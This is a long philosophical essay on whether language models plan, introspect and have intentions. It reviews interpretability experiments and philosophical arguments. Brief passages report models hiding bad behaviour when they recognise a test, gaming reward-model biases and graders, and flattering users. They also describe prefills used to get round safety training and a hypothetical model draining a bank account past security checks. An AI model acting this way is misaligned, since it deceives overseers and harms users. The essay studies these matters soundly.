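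A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model began writing the second. It made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and also influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "habit". When they put in the concept "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green", which made sense but no longer rhymed. *how a llm thinks*, an overview of the study, describes the model as choosing the last word first and then writing the line to fit it. The interventions support this description, because changing the feature would not have changed the line if the feature had only predicted its ending.

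Williams finds the evidence for planning fairly strong. A feature for a kind of rhyme activates features for several suitable words, much as a person with a goal considers ways to reach it. Distality, or how far ahead the states reach, is more modest. According to the summary of Williams's paper in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), the states can concern words at least ten tokens ahead. That is enough for a line of verse, but far short of long-term human plans such as those for retirement.

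Whether the rabbit feature has a directive function depends on what gives a state its function. If playing a certain causal role is enough, the feature qualifies. But if the function must come from the history that shaped the state, as teleosemantics requires, the answer depends on what training selected the feature for. In pretraining, a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, so the feature might have survived because it helped to predict rhymes, not because it helped to produce them. Later training, which rewards the model's own text, could give the feature a directive function. Williams therefore thinks the answer may differ between models. It may also change while a single model is running, because a model that is still reading a user's message isn't producing anything, and the same state might then only describe the text.

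The evidence is weakest on commitment. Features for other possible endings, such as "habit", were active along with "rabbit" and also influenced the line. Because software picks each word by a random draw, the same prompt might lead to "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on a few. Williams says the model is *biased* towards an ending, whereas a person who intends something has settled on it.

Friedman and Duede reply that people keep alternatives in mind too. A sensible planner often carries out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B available, so Plan B influences what she does even though she hasn't chosen it. An active alternative is therefore compatible with commitment. The switch to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" even looks like a fallback. But people turn to Plan B when Plan A runs into trouble, while the model can end on "habit" through random sampling alone, when nothing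 has gone wrong. A better test would leave the rabbit feature alone and force an awkward word into the middle of the line. If the model were committed to "rabbit", it should find another way to end the line on that word.

Later studies suggest that language models do plan in this way, but inconsistently. *What's the plan?* (2026) found planning circuits in other models that parallel those in Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a state as planning only if it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before it to fit. Some of the Qwen-3 models it tested met this standard in simple cases. For instance, a feature for "accountant" made the model write "an" rather than "a" before that word. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found that steering models towards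 a chosen word could elicit some further planning, and that this worked better in larger models. The largest Qwen-3 model in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* has 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

Here, too, a model can pass the information test but fail the use test. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of models and found that a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all of them. They then copied activity from one run into another to see whether the rhyme changed, and found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on the information at that point.

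Studies that use probes alone call for caution, because a feature of an output can be predictable without being intended. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, before a model has produced the first word of a reply, probes can predict the reply's length, which animal a story will feature and how confident an answer will be. But a friend might also predict from a man's tiredness that his letter will be short, although the man doesn't intend any particular length.

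### A word that the model didn't choose

A person who says the wrong word can often tell that it wasn't what she meant. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025) tests whether language models can do something similar. The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote a random word, such as "bread", in place of its answer (a *prefill*). Then they asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

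In the crucial version, the researchers also added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activity at a point before the word appeared. They had got this pattern by recording the model's activity just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. When they asked the same question as before, the model often accepted "bread" as the word it had meant.

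They ran 50 trials, each with a random sentence and a random word, and measured the *apology rate*, which is the share of trials in which the model said that the word was unintended. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. They compared trials in which they injected the matching concept, a random concept or nothing. To compare models, they subtracted the matching-concept rate from the lower of the other two rates, so a model couldn't score well just because any disturbance made it apologise less. They didn't count it as an apology if a model first said that it meant the word and then backed down, which makes the effect easier to find.

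Two further checks rule out simple explanations. Injecting the pattern during the question itself, after the prefilled word, didn't have a similar effect, so the injection didn't just make the model favour bread while it was answering. The researchers also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, to make sure it hadn't misread the sentence as containing the word "bread".

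Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drop in apologies. Many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network's *layers*, the successive stages in which it processes each token. It didn't work about two thirds of the way through, where the same model was best at noticing injected concepts when researchers asked about them directly. The researchers conclude that different mechanisms lie behind the two abilities. (Even the second was unreliable. Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept in only about 20% of trials, though it never reported one when there was none.)

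When the model accepted a planted word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, it gave a plausible explanation and stood by it; in another, it began to explain, found its explanation bizarre and retreated. Both explanations were false, because researchers had planted the concept. People do this too. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice the switch and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

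The experiment is good evidence that these models compare an output with an earlier internal state. If they had instead worked out from the sentence alone what they would probably have said, the injection shouldn't have mattered. But the comparison checks only whether the output matches the earlier state, not whether the state caused it, and here the researchers wrote the word. The model is like the voter whose neighbour lifts his arm, except that it doesn't notice that someone else produced the output.

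The comparison also doesn't require much self-knowledge. The researchers suggest a simple mechanism, in which some part of the network checks how likely the word was, given the activity before it. This would be useful for predicting text in general, and would help a chatbot detect prefills, which people often use to get round its safety training. On this explanation, the earlier state is a stored prediction of the next word, and the researchers put "intentions" in quotation marks when they describe it.

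A chatbot's prediction of its own next word differs from a weather forecast because software uses the prediction to choose the word. The state that forecasts the output therefore also helps to produce it, much as a bee's dance both describes where food is and directs other bees to it. The state would be more like an intention if it also shaped several words leading up to a later one, as the rabbit feature did, but it can't do this when the answer is a single word.

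### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, another Anthropic team introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a way to look for such states without deciding beforehand what they are about (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For each layer, the team calculated how a small change in activity would affect the model's output at that point in the text and later, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. With these averages, they can turn the activity at any moment into a ranked list of words the activity disposes the model to say. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model is ready to talk about, rather than what it happens to say in one text.

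The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lists as it counted. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe another test in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed 9 and then 7. So the model can keep track of one task while writing text for another, which an agent with a plan also has to do.

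To test whether these states have any effect, the researchers replaced the model's state for "Spanish" with one for "French" as it processed a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". It gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The state therefore worked like a belief about the passage, which the model used to answer questions. It can't have been an intention to write in Spanish, because replacing it would then have changed the language of the continuation, so whatever kept the model writing Spanish was somewhere else.

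Other experiments come closer to detecting intentions. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model trained to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In a model trained to exploit its scoring system's biases, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". These words are suggestive, but a list of words has no direction of fit, so it doesn't show whether the model aims at a trick or only represents one. It also doesn't show whose trick it is. When Claude received fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake" and "fraud", presumably because the model had noticed somebody else's deception. To learn whether "trick" marks an aim, researchers would have to remove the corresponding internal state and see whether the model stopped writing malicious code.

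The researchers did the same kind of experiment with a different state, a model's recognition that it was being tested. In some safety tests, the lens revealed this recognition even though the model didn't mention it in its output. When the researchers removed the states for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes behaved badly in ways that it had previously concealed, so the recognition had been affecting its behaviour.

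The best evidence of steering comes from training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in the same situations also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens while the model worked, and removing the corresponding internal states largely undid the improvement. The principles the model was ready to state if asked were thus also guiding its behaviour when nobody asked. This resembles a standing policy, such as a man's intention never to drink before driving, more than a plan to produce one particular result.

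The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it can show "trick" but not a whole plan to trick someone. Dehaene and colleagues stress that the model has little of the brain's self-sustaining activity and no lasting memory of events. A person's intention to retire can last for decades while she thinks about other things, and the experiments don't show a language model state that lasts in this way.

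Anthropic has practical reasons to want such tools. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of a model's misbehaviour often depend on what it was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so their output may reveal less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

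### What the user wanted

Representing somebody's intention is different from having one. A waiter can know that a customer wants the bill and still not bring it. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) found something similar in small open models.

Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made. Both messages end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one, the sender has just mentioned being proud of it and wants recognition, while in the other, the sender has asked for blunt criticism. Kwon trained a probe to predict which of the two the sender wanted from a model's activity just before the reply, using seven ways of phrasing each wish for training and an eighth for testing. The probe was right every time in all six models, while a program given only the words did no better than chance. In four of the models, the probe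 still did well when both kinds of message contained an explicit request. It was also right 87–95% of the time when the sender only hinted, such as by saying that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, though predictions from the words alone were right 65% of the time on these messages.

The replies were less impressive. Kwon counted how often a model left out feedback when the sender wanted only recognition, and then added a pattern closely related to the one that the probe had found:

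| Model | Normal replies without unwanted feedback | With the added pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models contained information about the sender's wish, but their replies often didn't reflect it. Telling Qwen2.5-3B what the sender wanted raised the figure to 93%, which was nearly as effective as the added pattern. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

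The layer at which Kwon added the pattern also mattered. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but adding the pattern there hardly changed the replies, while adding it at layer 28 removed the unwanted feedback completely. Kwon takes this to mean that the model represents the wish before it uses it, but admits that many other features might show the same delay, including ones that models do act on.

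The rabbit feature was about the model's own upcoming output, and changing it changed the line, whereas the state in Kwon's study was about another person's wish and, in half of the models, often failed to guide the reply. Decoding "wants recognition" from a model with a probe doesn't show that the model is trying to give any. Kwon describes the wish as communicative intent in Grice's sense, but the probe distinguishes only what senders want, not whether they want the model to recognise that wish.

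Friedman and Duede think that all such methods are too fragile to settle what mental states a model has. A probe tests only for the concepts that researchers choose, and they may choose the wrong ones. When researchers looked for a model's picture of the board in the game Othello, for example, the results were very different depending on whether they labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". A probe may also fail to separate states that play similar roles. A barrister can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it, and her behaviour elsewhere, when the stakes or the evidence change, distinguishes acceptance from belief. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with a model's behaviour in many settings and use internal methods alongside it.

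They are right that one state in one kind of task is thin evidence, and one of Kwon's own results supports them. In a further test, senders described a difficulty and wanted either sympathy or a solution. The probe again identified which they wanted, with 71–86% accuracy. But when Kwon tried to change the replies by adding the corresponding pattern, it had about as much effect as random patterns of the same strength. So the method that had worked for birdhouses found nothing here that specifically controlled the reply.

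But behaviour alone can also fail to show what is happening inside a model. The continued Spanish passage gave no sign that researchers had changed how the model would answer a question about the passage's language, and a finished couplet looks the same whether or not the model chose the rhyme first. In both cases, researchers learned something by changing an internal state and observing what the model did next. This method is closer to what Friedman and Duede recommend than their criticism of probes might suggest.

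## Whether artificial systems have intentions of their own

Suppose a theatre manager asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to stop the theatre's website from selling the same seat twice. The agent writes a plan and finds the fault. When its first repair fails a test, it tries another, and six hours later it reports that the website works. If a human programmer had done this, nobody would doubt that she intended to fix the website. Researchers might also find a state inside the agent that represents the repaired website and steers its work. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the agent intended anything, because they disagree about what else an intention requires.

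### Representing and acting

Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories of belief and desire, nearly all of which appeal to some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. We can set out the issue as an argument:

1. A system has beliefs, desires and intentions if it represents the world and is reliably disposed to act on its representations in pursuit of goals.
2. Language models represent the world.
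3. Language models have reliable dispositions of this kind.
4. So language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

In the version of their paper published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein defend the claim about representations and leave the claim about dispositions open.

Part of their evidence for representations is a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could predict the contents of each of the 64 squares from the network's activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. The network did equally well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training data, so it hadn't just memorised games.

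They think a system can have the relevant dispositions even if it only produces text, since a person who could act only through text would still have desires. Coding agents have strengthened the case, because they break a large task into smaller ones and change their approach when a plan fails. But the user sets the goal, and nothing carries over from one session to the next. Training may also leave a model with competing tendencies and no clear order among its goals.

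Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious objection. A small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which is odd if the model is pursuing a goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a new agent, so that one wants to write poetry and another wants to win at chess. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the differences, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

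Either reply might be right, but researchers seem to need a measure of whether a particular aim is stable, not whether the system is stable in general. A man who changes his opinion of a film to suit his company can still have a stable intention to go to work every morning. Researchers can test one aim at a time, in this case by checking whether the theatre's agent would pursue the same result however the manager worded her request.

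In a 2025 book-length defence of AI cognition, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. A sceptic will say that a chatbot only produces text that *serves* as an answer, as a departure board does for a passenger who wants to know when the train leaves.

Cappelen and Dever contrast chatbots with ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' remarks into questions. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Cappelen and Dever hold that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA but not with a language model. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen an illusion. That is a fair warning,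 but if we dismissed every improvement as a better illusion, no behaviour could ever be evidence of a mind.

### The best explanation

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, asks for more than intention. He thinks that free will requires an agent with goals, alternatives to choose between, and control over what it does. His argument that an AI system could have it runs roughly as follows:

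1. If we explain a system's behaviour best by treating it as an agent that chooses and controls its actions, we have good evidence that it is one.
2. We may explain some AI systems best in this way.
3. So we may have good evidence that some AI systems are such agents.

List thinks we already have good reasons to treat many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, but he doesn't try to settle whether any current system has free will. He adapts Dennett's view that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. List takes the success of explanations that treat a system as an agent only as evidence of agency, just as successful explanations in physics are evidence that gravity exists.

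List uses "control" to mean that a mental state makes the difference to an action. A committee member who intends to vote yes would raise her arm in other similar circumstances too, but she wouldn't raise it without that intention. This definition fits well with experiments that change a state inside a network and observe the output. It also explains why List isn't troubled that computers run deterministic algorithms. A full description of the circuits might leave only one possible next step, while a description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves several open. He thinks the second description is the relevant one for choice, in people as well as machines.

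List doesn't want to credit thermostats or simple chess programs with free will, because we can explain them well without mentioning choice. He suggests that a system might qualify if it were so complex that other explanations were practically infeasible. Such complexity can't be enough by itself, since the weather is also too complex to predict from its molecules, and nobody thinks it makes choices. An explanation in terms of the system's goals also has to succeed. One seems to succeed for the theatre's agent, since we can use it to predict that the agent will try a second repair if the first fails a test.

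### Symbols and sampling

The best-known argument on the other side is Searle's. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out excellent answers, also in Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand the questions or mean anything by the answers. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for intentionality, the property of being about something. If he is right, it isn't enough for intentions either, because they have to be about something. Although a language model doesn't work from a rule book that somebody wrote, the man could in principle do the model's arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese.

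The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese, just as a person understands English although none of her brain cells does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he might contain a second system whose understanding he didn't share. Our intuitions about a man who could memorise such a book are weak evidence, so we shouldn't reject this idea just because it sounds absurd.

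Even if Searle is right, his argument does not rule out machines with intentions. He accepted that brains are machines that produce minds, and a system that runs a program might have intentions because of something besides the program, such as its connections with the world. Searle considered putting the room inside a robot, with a camera supplying some of the symbols, and thought that the man would understand no more than before. But in his story, programmers write the rules. According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on the history that shaped it, so states that a network developed in training might have content that the rule book's symbols lack.

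Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, combines Searle's conclusion with an argument about moral responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models aren't morally responsible for anything.

Keshet adds that this kind of agency is what free will amounts to when we hold people responsible. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend can defend or regret the lie, whereas someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure hasn't committed himself to anything, and we don't normally blame him.

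The title refers to the random draw that picks each token, which means the same prompt can lead to different replies. Keshet argues that drawing a reply at random doesn't amount to choosing it. He is right that randomness doesn't make anybody the author of a result, but it doesn't rule out an intention either. A woman who tosses a coin to decide between two roads to the coast still intends to get to the coast. If the theatre's agent would repair the website whichever words the software drew, the draws are no evidence that it lacks that aim.

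Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn from correct text and not from their own output, and that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pretraining, but developers also reward models for the results of their own attempts, which the models produce by sampling. The claim that nothing in a model resembles owning or disowning an output is not quite true either, since some models disown a word that researchers have planted unless it matches an earlier internal state.

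More importantly, Keshet's commitments are far more demanding than Bratman's. A toddler who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits has an intention and even a plan, but nobody thinks she is morally responsible for much. So we could accept Keshet's conclusion about responsibility and still think language models have intentions.

### Goals that come from users

A manager who tells an AI agent to fix a website wanted it fixed before the agent was involved. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that an agent's desires are "parasitic" on such instructions. Others object that many AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. List replies that such a system may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. It would be odd to deny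 that the drone took any initiative merely because somebody once switched it on.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) say that agency comes in different profiles, and list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, has a low agency profile but still counts as an agent of sorts. Chai and Railton say that people still set the main goals of most AI systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They don't think agency has to be limited in this way, because people and animals also form and change their ultimate goals.

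An intention can be someone's own even if the idea came from someone else. A plumber who mends a tap because a customer asked him to still intends to mend it. He also has wider aims, such as earning a living, that lead him to take the job. The theatre's agent may have no such aims. It might therefore intend to repair the website, and to run a test that nobody mentioned, without any further reason of its own for doing the job.

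### Wanting to communicate

The agent could repair the website without wanting anybody to understand anything. But if the agent meant its final report to *tell* the manager that the website works, then on Grice's analysis it wanted her to believe this partly because she recognised that it wanted her to.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) tries to be as generous to chatbots as possible. He adopts what he calls a "shallow" theory of belief and desire, like Dennett's, because it requires nothing in particular of a system's internal structure. In an informal experiment, he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. We can easily predict the second answer if we suppose that the chatbot believes the first and wants to give helpful replies,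 but nobody could predict it by working through the network's billions of weights.

Frankish nevertheless faces a dilemma, because he finds it implausible that chatbots have communicative desires and perform speech acts such as asserting and promising, but also implausible that they don't. He concludes that chatbots have few kinds of mental state and do just one kind of thing intentionally. The obvious candidate is producing a suitable reply, much as a chess program only makes moves. This is an attractive answer for a simple chatbot, but it fits the theatre's agent less well, because repairing a website isn't just a way of replying to somebody.

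Stone and Stojnić think that chatbots' sentences have meaning without communicative intentions, and they give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Developers train a chatbot to score well on a *reward model*, a small network that predicts which answers people prefer.

- The reward model scores texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that express a particular claim. If a user writes "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P", a flattering chatbot might begin with "Yes" whichever is right, and even reply "Yes, it's Q".
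- The scores reflect what paid raters liked on average, not what the present user believes or wants.
- An intention commits an agent to an outcome and closes off other options. Choosing whatever promises the best score needn't involve any such commitment.
- Even an aim of changing the user's mind wouldn't be enough, because Grice requires the change to come about through the user's recognition of the aim.

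They add that retrieved documents, tools and step-by-step reasoning don't help. These constrain what the system produces, but in their view the same reward model still guides the choice.

Most of this is less convincing for an agent with a long task. Developers can train such an agent by rewarding code that passes tests, so the score depends on the result rather than on anybody's taste in wording. A reward model is also used during training, and normally plays no part when a user talks to the finished system. The trained network may be able to track the present user even if the raters were other people, much as children learn to talk from their families and go on to talk to strangers. Kwon's probes found information about what a particular sender wanted, though half of the models often failed to use it.

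Plans are also some evidence of commitment. The theatre's agent writes down five steps and works through them for hours without comparing every possible action at each point. Stone and Stojnić could reply that the written plan is just more text that constrains the next choice, but Bratman thinks plans are for constraining later choices. A better reason for doubt would be evidence that the agent drops its plan for no reason, for instance whenever it comes across a file that mentions another task.

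None of this addresses Grice's requirement about recognition. Suppose that the agent needs permission to delete some old bookings and writes to the manager to ask for it. It can normally get permission only if she recognises that it is asking. We could check whether the agent rewords its message if she takes it for a progress report, and whether it skips the request if a settings file already grants permission. Even if it does both, it might only be trying to get the word "yes" into the conversation, so we should also check what it does if she writes "yes" in answer to a different question. If the agent points out the misunderstanding and asks again, its behaviour depends on what she has understood, which comes close to what Grice described.

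Justin Tiehen argues that language models can't have the communicative intentions that speech acts require. These intentions need *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Theory of mind is a theory about causes, such as what leads people to believe things, and Tiehen holds that language models can't learn causal relations. He draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that correlations alone don't reveal causes. But people write down much of what they know about causes, and an AI agent that changes a line of code and reruns a test is doing an experiment. So the fact that such systems began by predicting text isn't enough to show that they can't learn about causes.

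### Is the standard too high?

Montemayor and other critics have argued that language models lack communicative goals and can't take part in joint activities. In a 2025 paper, Attah replies that such arguments rest on strong Gricean assumptions about what people do when they talk, and that the evidence about people doesn't support those assumptions. If ordinary speakers don't form elaborate intentions about what their listeners will recognize, the lack of such intentions doesn't distinguish language models from people.

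According to Freire and colleagues, Attah concludes that models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, which involves "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". Models would then differ from people mainly in lacking metalinguistic agency, which presumably means reflective control over their own use of language. Freire and colleagues reply that having many possible outputs may not be enough for a communicative intention.

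Attah is right that we shouldn't ask more of a chatbot than of someone asking for the salt, though Grice would have agreed. But the weak sense of intention seems too weak, because a music player on shuffle also selects from thousands of possibilities. A sensible standard would lie between the weak and strong senses: the intention could be implicit, but what the speaker does next would have to depend on whether the hearer has understood.

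In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) suggests that training and prompts may well give chatbots something like goals, and so doesn't want to dismiss them as speakers just because they supposedly lack intentions. Piwek asks instead whether they take part in the social practice of speaking. On an account that Piwek takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, someone who asserts that it is raining commits to not saying that it's dry, and others may ask for a reason, such as the wet tiles outside.

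In 2024 Piwek disputed chatbots' answers to a multiplication of two large numbers. Google's Gemini always conceded that the user was right, even when he was clearly wrong. ChatGPT offered to redo the calculation after every challenge. Piwek thinks these responses are appropriate for a machine, but not for a speaker who cares about what he has said. In his view, speaking requires caring how others assess one's contributions and joining in the assessment of theirs. He uses the term "chatbot conceit" for designing a text generator to look as if it does this.

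The behaviour of two systems in 2024 is weak evidence about systems in 2026, and a chatbot that defended its correct answers would answer part of the complaint. The demand that speakers care how their words are understood is harder to assess. A bored call-centre worker reading from a script may not care at all, but he is still speaking. So a speaker doesn't have to care about each utterance, although being able to speak at all may require being a creature that cares.

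Austin's distinctions between kinds of speech act, as Green explains them, show that being a speaker is a matter of degree. Somebody who knows a little Swahili grammar but not what the words mean can produce the sentence "Mbwa anabweka", with the noun and verb in the right places. Austin called this a *phatic* act. If she knows the sentence means that the dog barks, she performs a *locutionary* act, as an actor does on stage. If she also commits herself to its truth, she performs an *illocutionary* act, in this case an assertion. Green argues that language models perform at least phatic acts and takes no position on the other two. Leighton similarly holds that language models are sensitive to the norms of a language and take part in linguistic practices, but can't be responsible to those norms in the way that a full speaker is.

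### What would have the intention?

So far we have spoken of "the agent" without saying what it is. It could be the trained network, one running conversation, the character the network plays, or the network together with its memory and tools.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why it is doubtful that the network itself has intentions. A model learns from text written by people with many different beliefs and aims. Working out what a document's author believes and is trying to do helps to predict how the document will continue. Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believed one set of claims, others believed a different set, and the rest believed both, even where the two conflicted. Each article had a single author, but nothing in it identified the author's type.

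Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. Halfway through an article, a probe could identify the author's type from the network's activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the activity to the average for the first type, the network wrote like that type of author 89% of the time. The network represented different authors' beliefs and could write as if it held them, but it had no consistent beliefs of its own from one article to the next. Andreas concludes that a network like this is clearly not an agent with communicative intentions, although we can easily make it act like one.

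A modern chatbot is more consistent, because its developers have trained it to behave as a particular kind of assistant. But the same network may be helping a restaurant defend a lawsuit in one conversation and helping the customer suing it in another. If both aims belonged to the network, it would intend each side to win. Aims that appear in every conversation more plausibly belong to the network. If the later o3 checkpoints were trying to satisfy the grader, for example, that aim came from training and not from any one prompt. Frankish also points out that an abstract model such as GPT-4 can't cause anything, so he takes the agent to be a physical copy of it on a server.

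Treating each conversation as a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, solves the problem of the lawsuit, but it makes these agents very short-lived. Suppose the theatre's agent reaches its text limit after three hours, and the software starts a new conversation that begins with the old one's notes. On this view, the first agent never carries out its intention to repair the website, and a second agent adopts the same aim and finishes the job.

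Murray Shanahan and colleagues have proposed treating a chatbot's dialogue as role-play, and Freire and colleagues recommend this view. If a user asks for a story in which a swindler plans to rob a widow, the plan is the swindler's, and a language model that writes the story needn't intend a robbery any more than a novelist would. Perhaps the helpful assistant is also a character, and its intentions are equally fictional.

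This works well for stories and for a chatbot's remarks about its feelings, but badly once the character can do things. If an actor playing a thief really empties the till, he can't excuse himself by saying only his character was stealing. Similarly, suppose a model playing the swindler has access to the widow's bank account and transfers her money, finding a way round each security check. An aim that it represented as the swindler's is now guiding real actions, and calling that aim fictional wouldn't help us predict what the system will do next.

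The remaining candidate is the whole system, including its notes and tools. List favours something like this. He attributes free will to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as we attribute it to people and not to their brains. On this view, the theatre's agent kept a single intention for all six hours, and the restart was only an interruption. This answer does most to address Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about blank slates. Strangely, it also implies that the intention might survive if engineers replaced the network with a newer one halfway through. But a company can carry out a plan after everyone who made it has left, and List argues that companies are agents too.

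Different intentions can have different bearers. A lasting tendency to please graders could belong to the network, and a plan to repair a website could belong to the system that keeps the notes. When somebody says that "the AI" intended something, we should ask how long the aim lasted and what kept it going.

### Consciousness, moral status and responsibility

If intentions require consciousness, most of this evidence is irrelevant. List thinks they don't. An observer can establish whether a system has goals, alternatives and control, whereas consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be the system. He thinks a being could in principle have free will without experiencing anything, or have experiences without ever making a choice. He admits that some philosophers take agency or intentionality to depend on consciousness, but he prefers to keep the concepts separate. This seems sensible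 for intentions as Bratman describes them, since an aim can guide conduct and rule out alternatives whether or not anybody feels it. Followers of Searle will reply that a system without at least the possibility of consciousness only behaves as if it had an aim.

On their view, current systems probably don't have intentions of their own. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of a system with subjective experience existing was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100.

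Desires may also matter for *moral status*, which a being has if it can be harmed or otherwise deserves moral consideration. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that whether a being can be harmed depends on whether its desires can be satisfied, and add that something more, such as full consciousness, may be necessary. So even if the theatre's agent wanted to finish its work, it wouldn't follow that the manager would wrong it by switching it off.

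List and Keshet both hold that being responsible takes more than having intentions. List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. He thinks that great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. Some future AI systems might have both. Keshet thinks that systems built like today's can't be responsible at all, and that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. If the theatre's agent deleted a whole season's bookings, Keshet would therefore hold those people and institutions responsible, even if the deletion had been part of the agent's plan.
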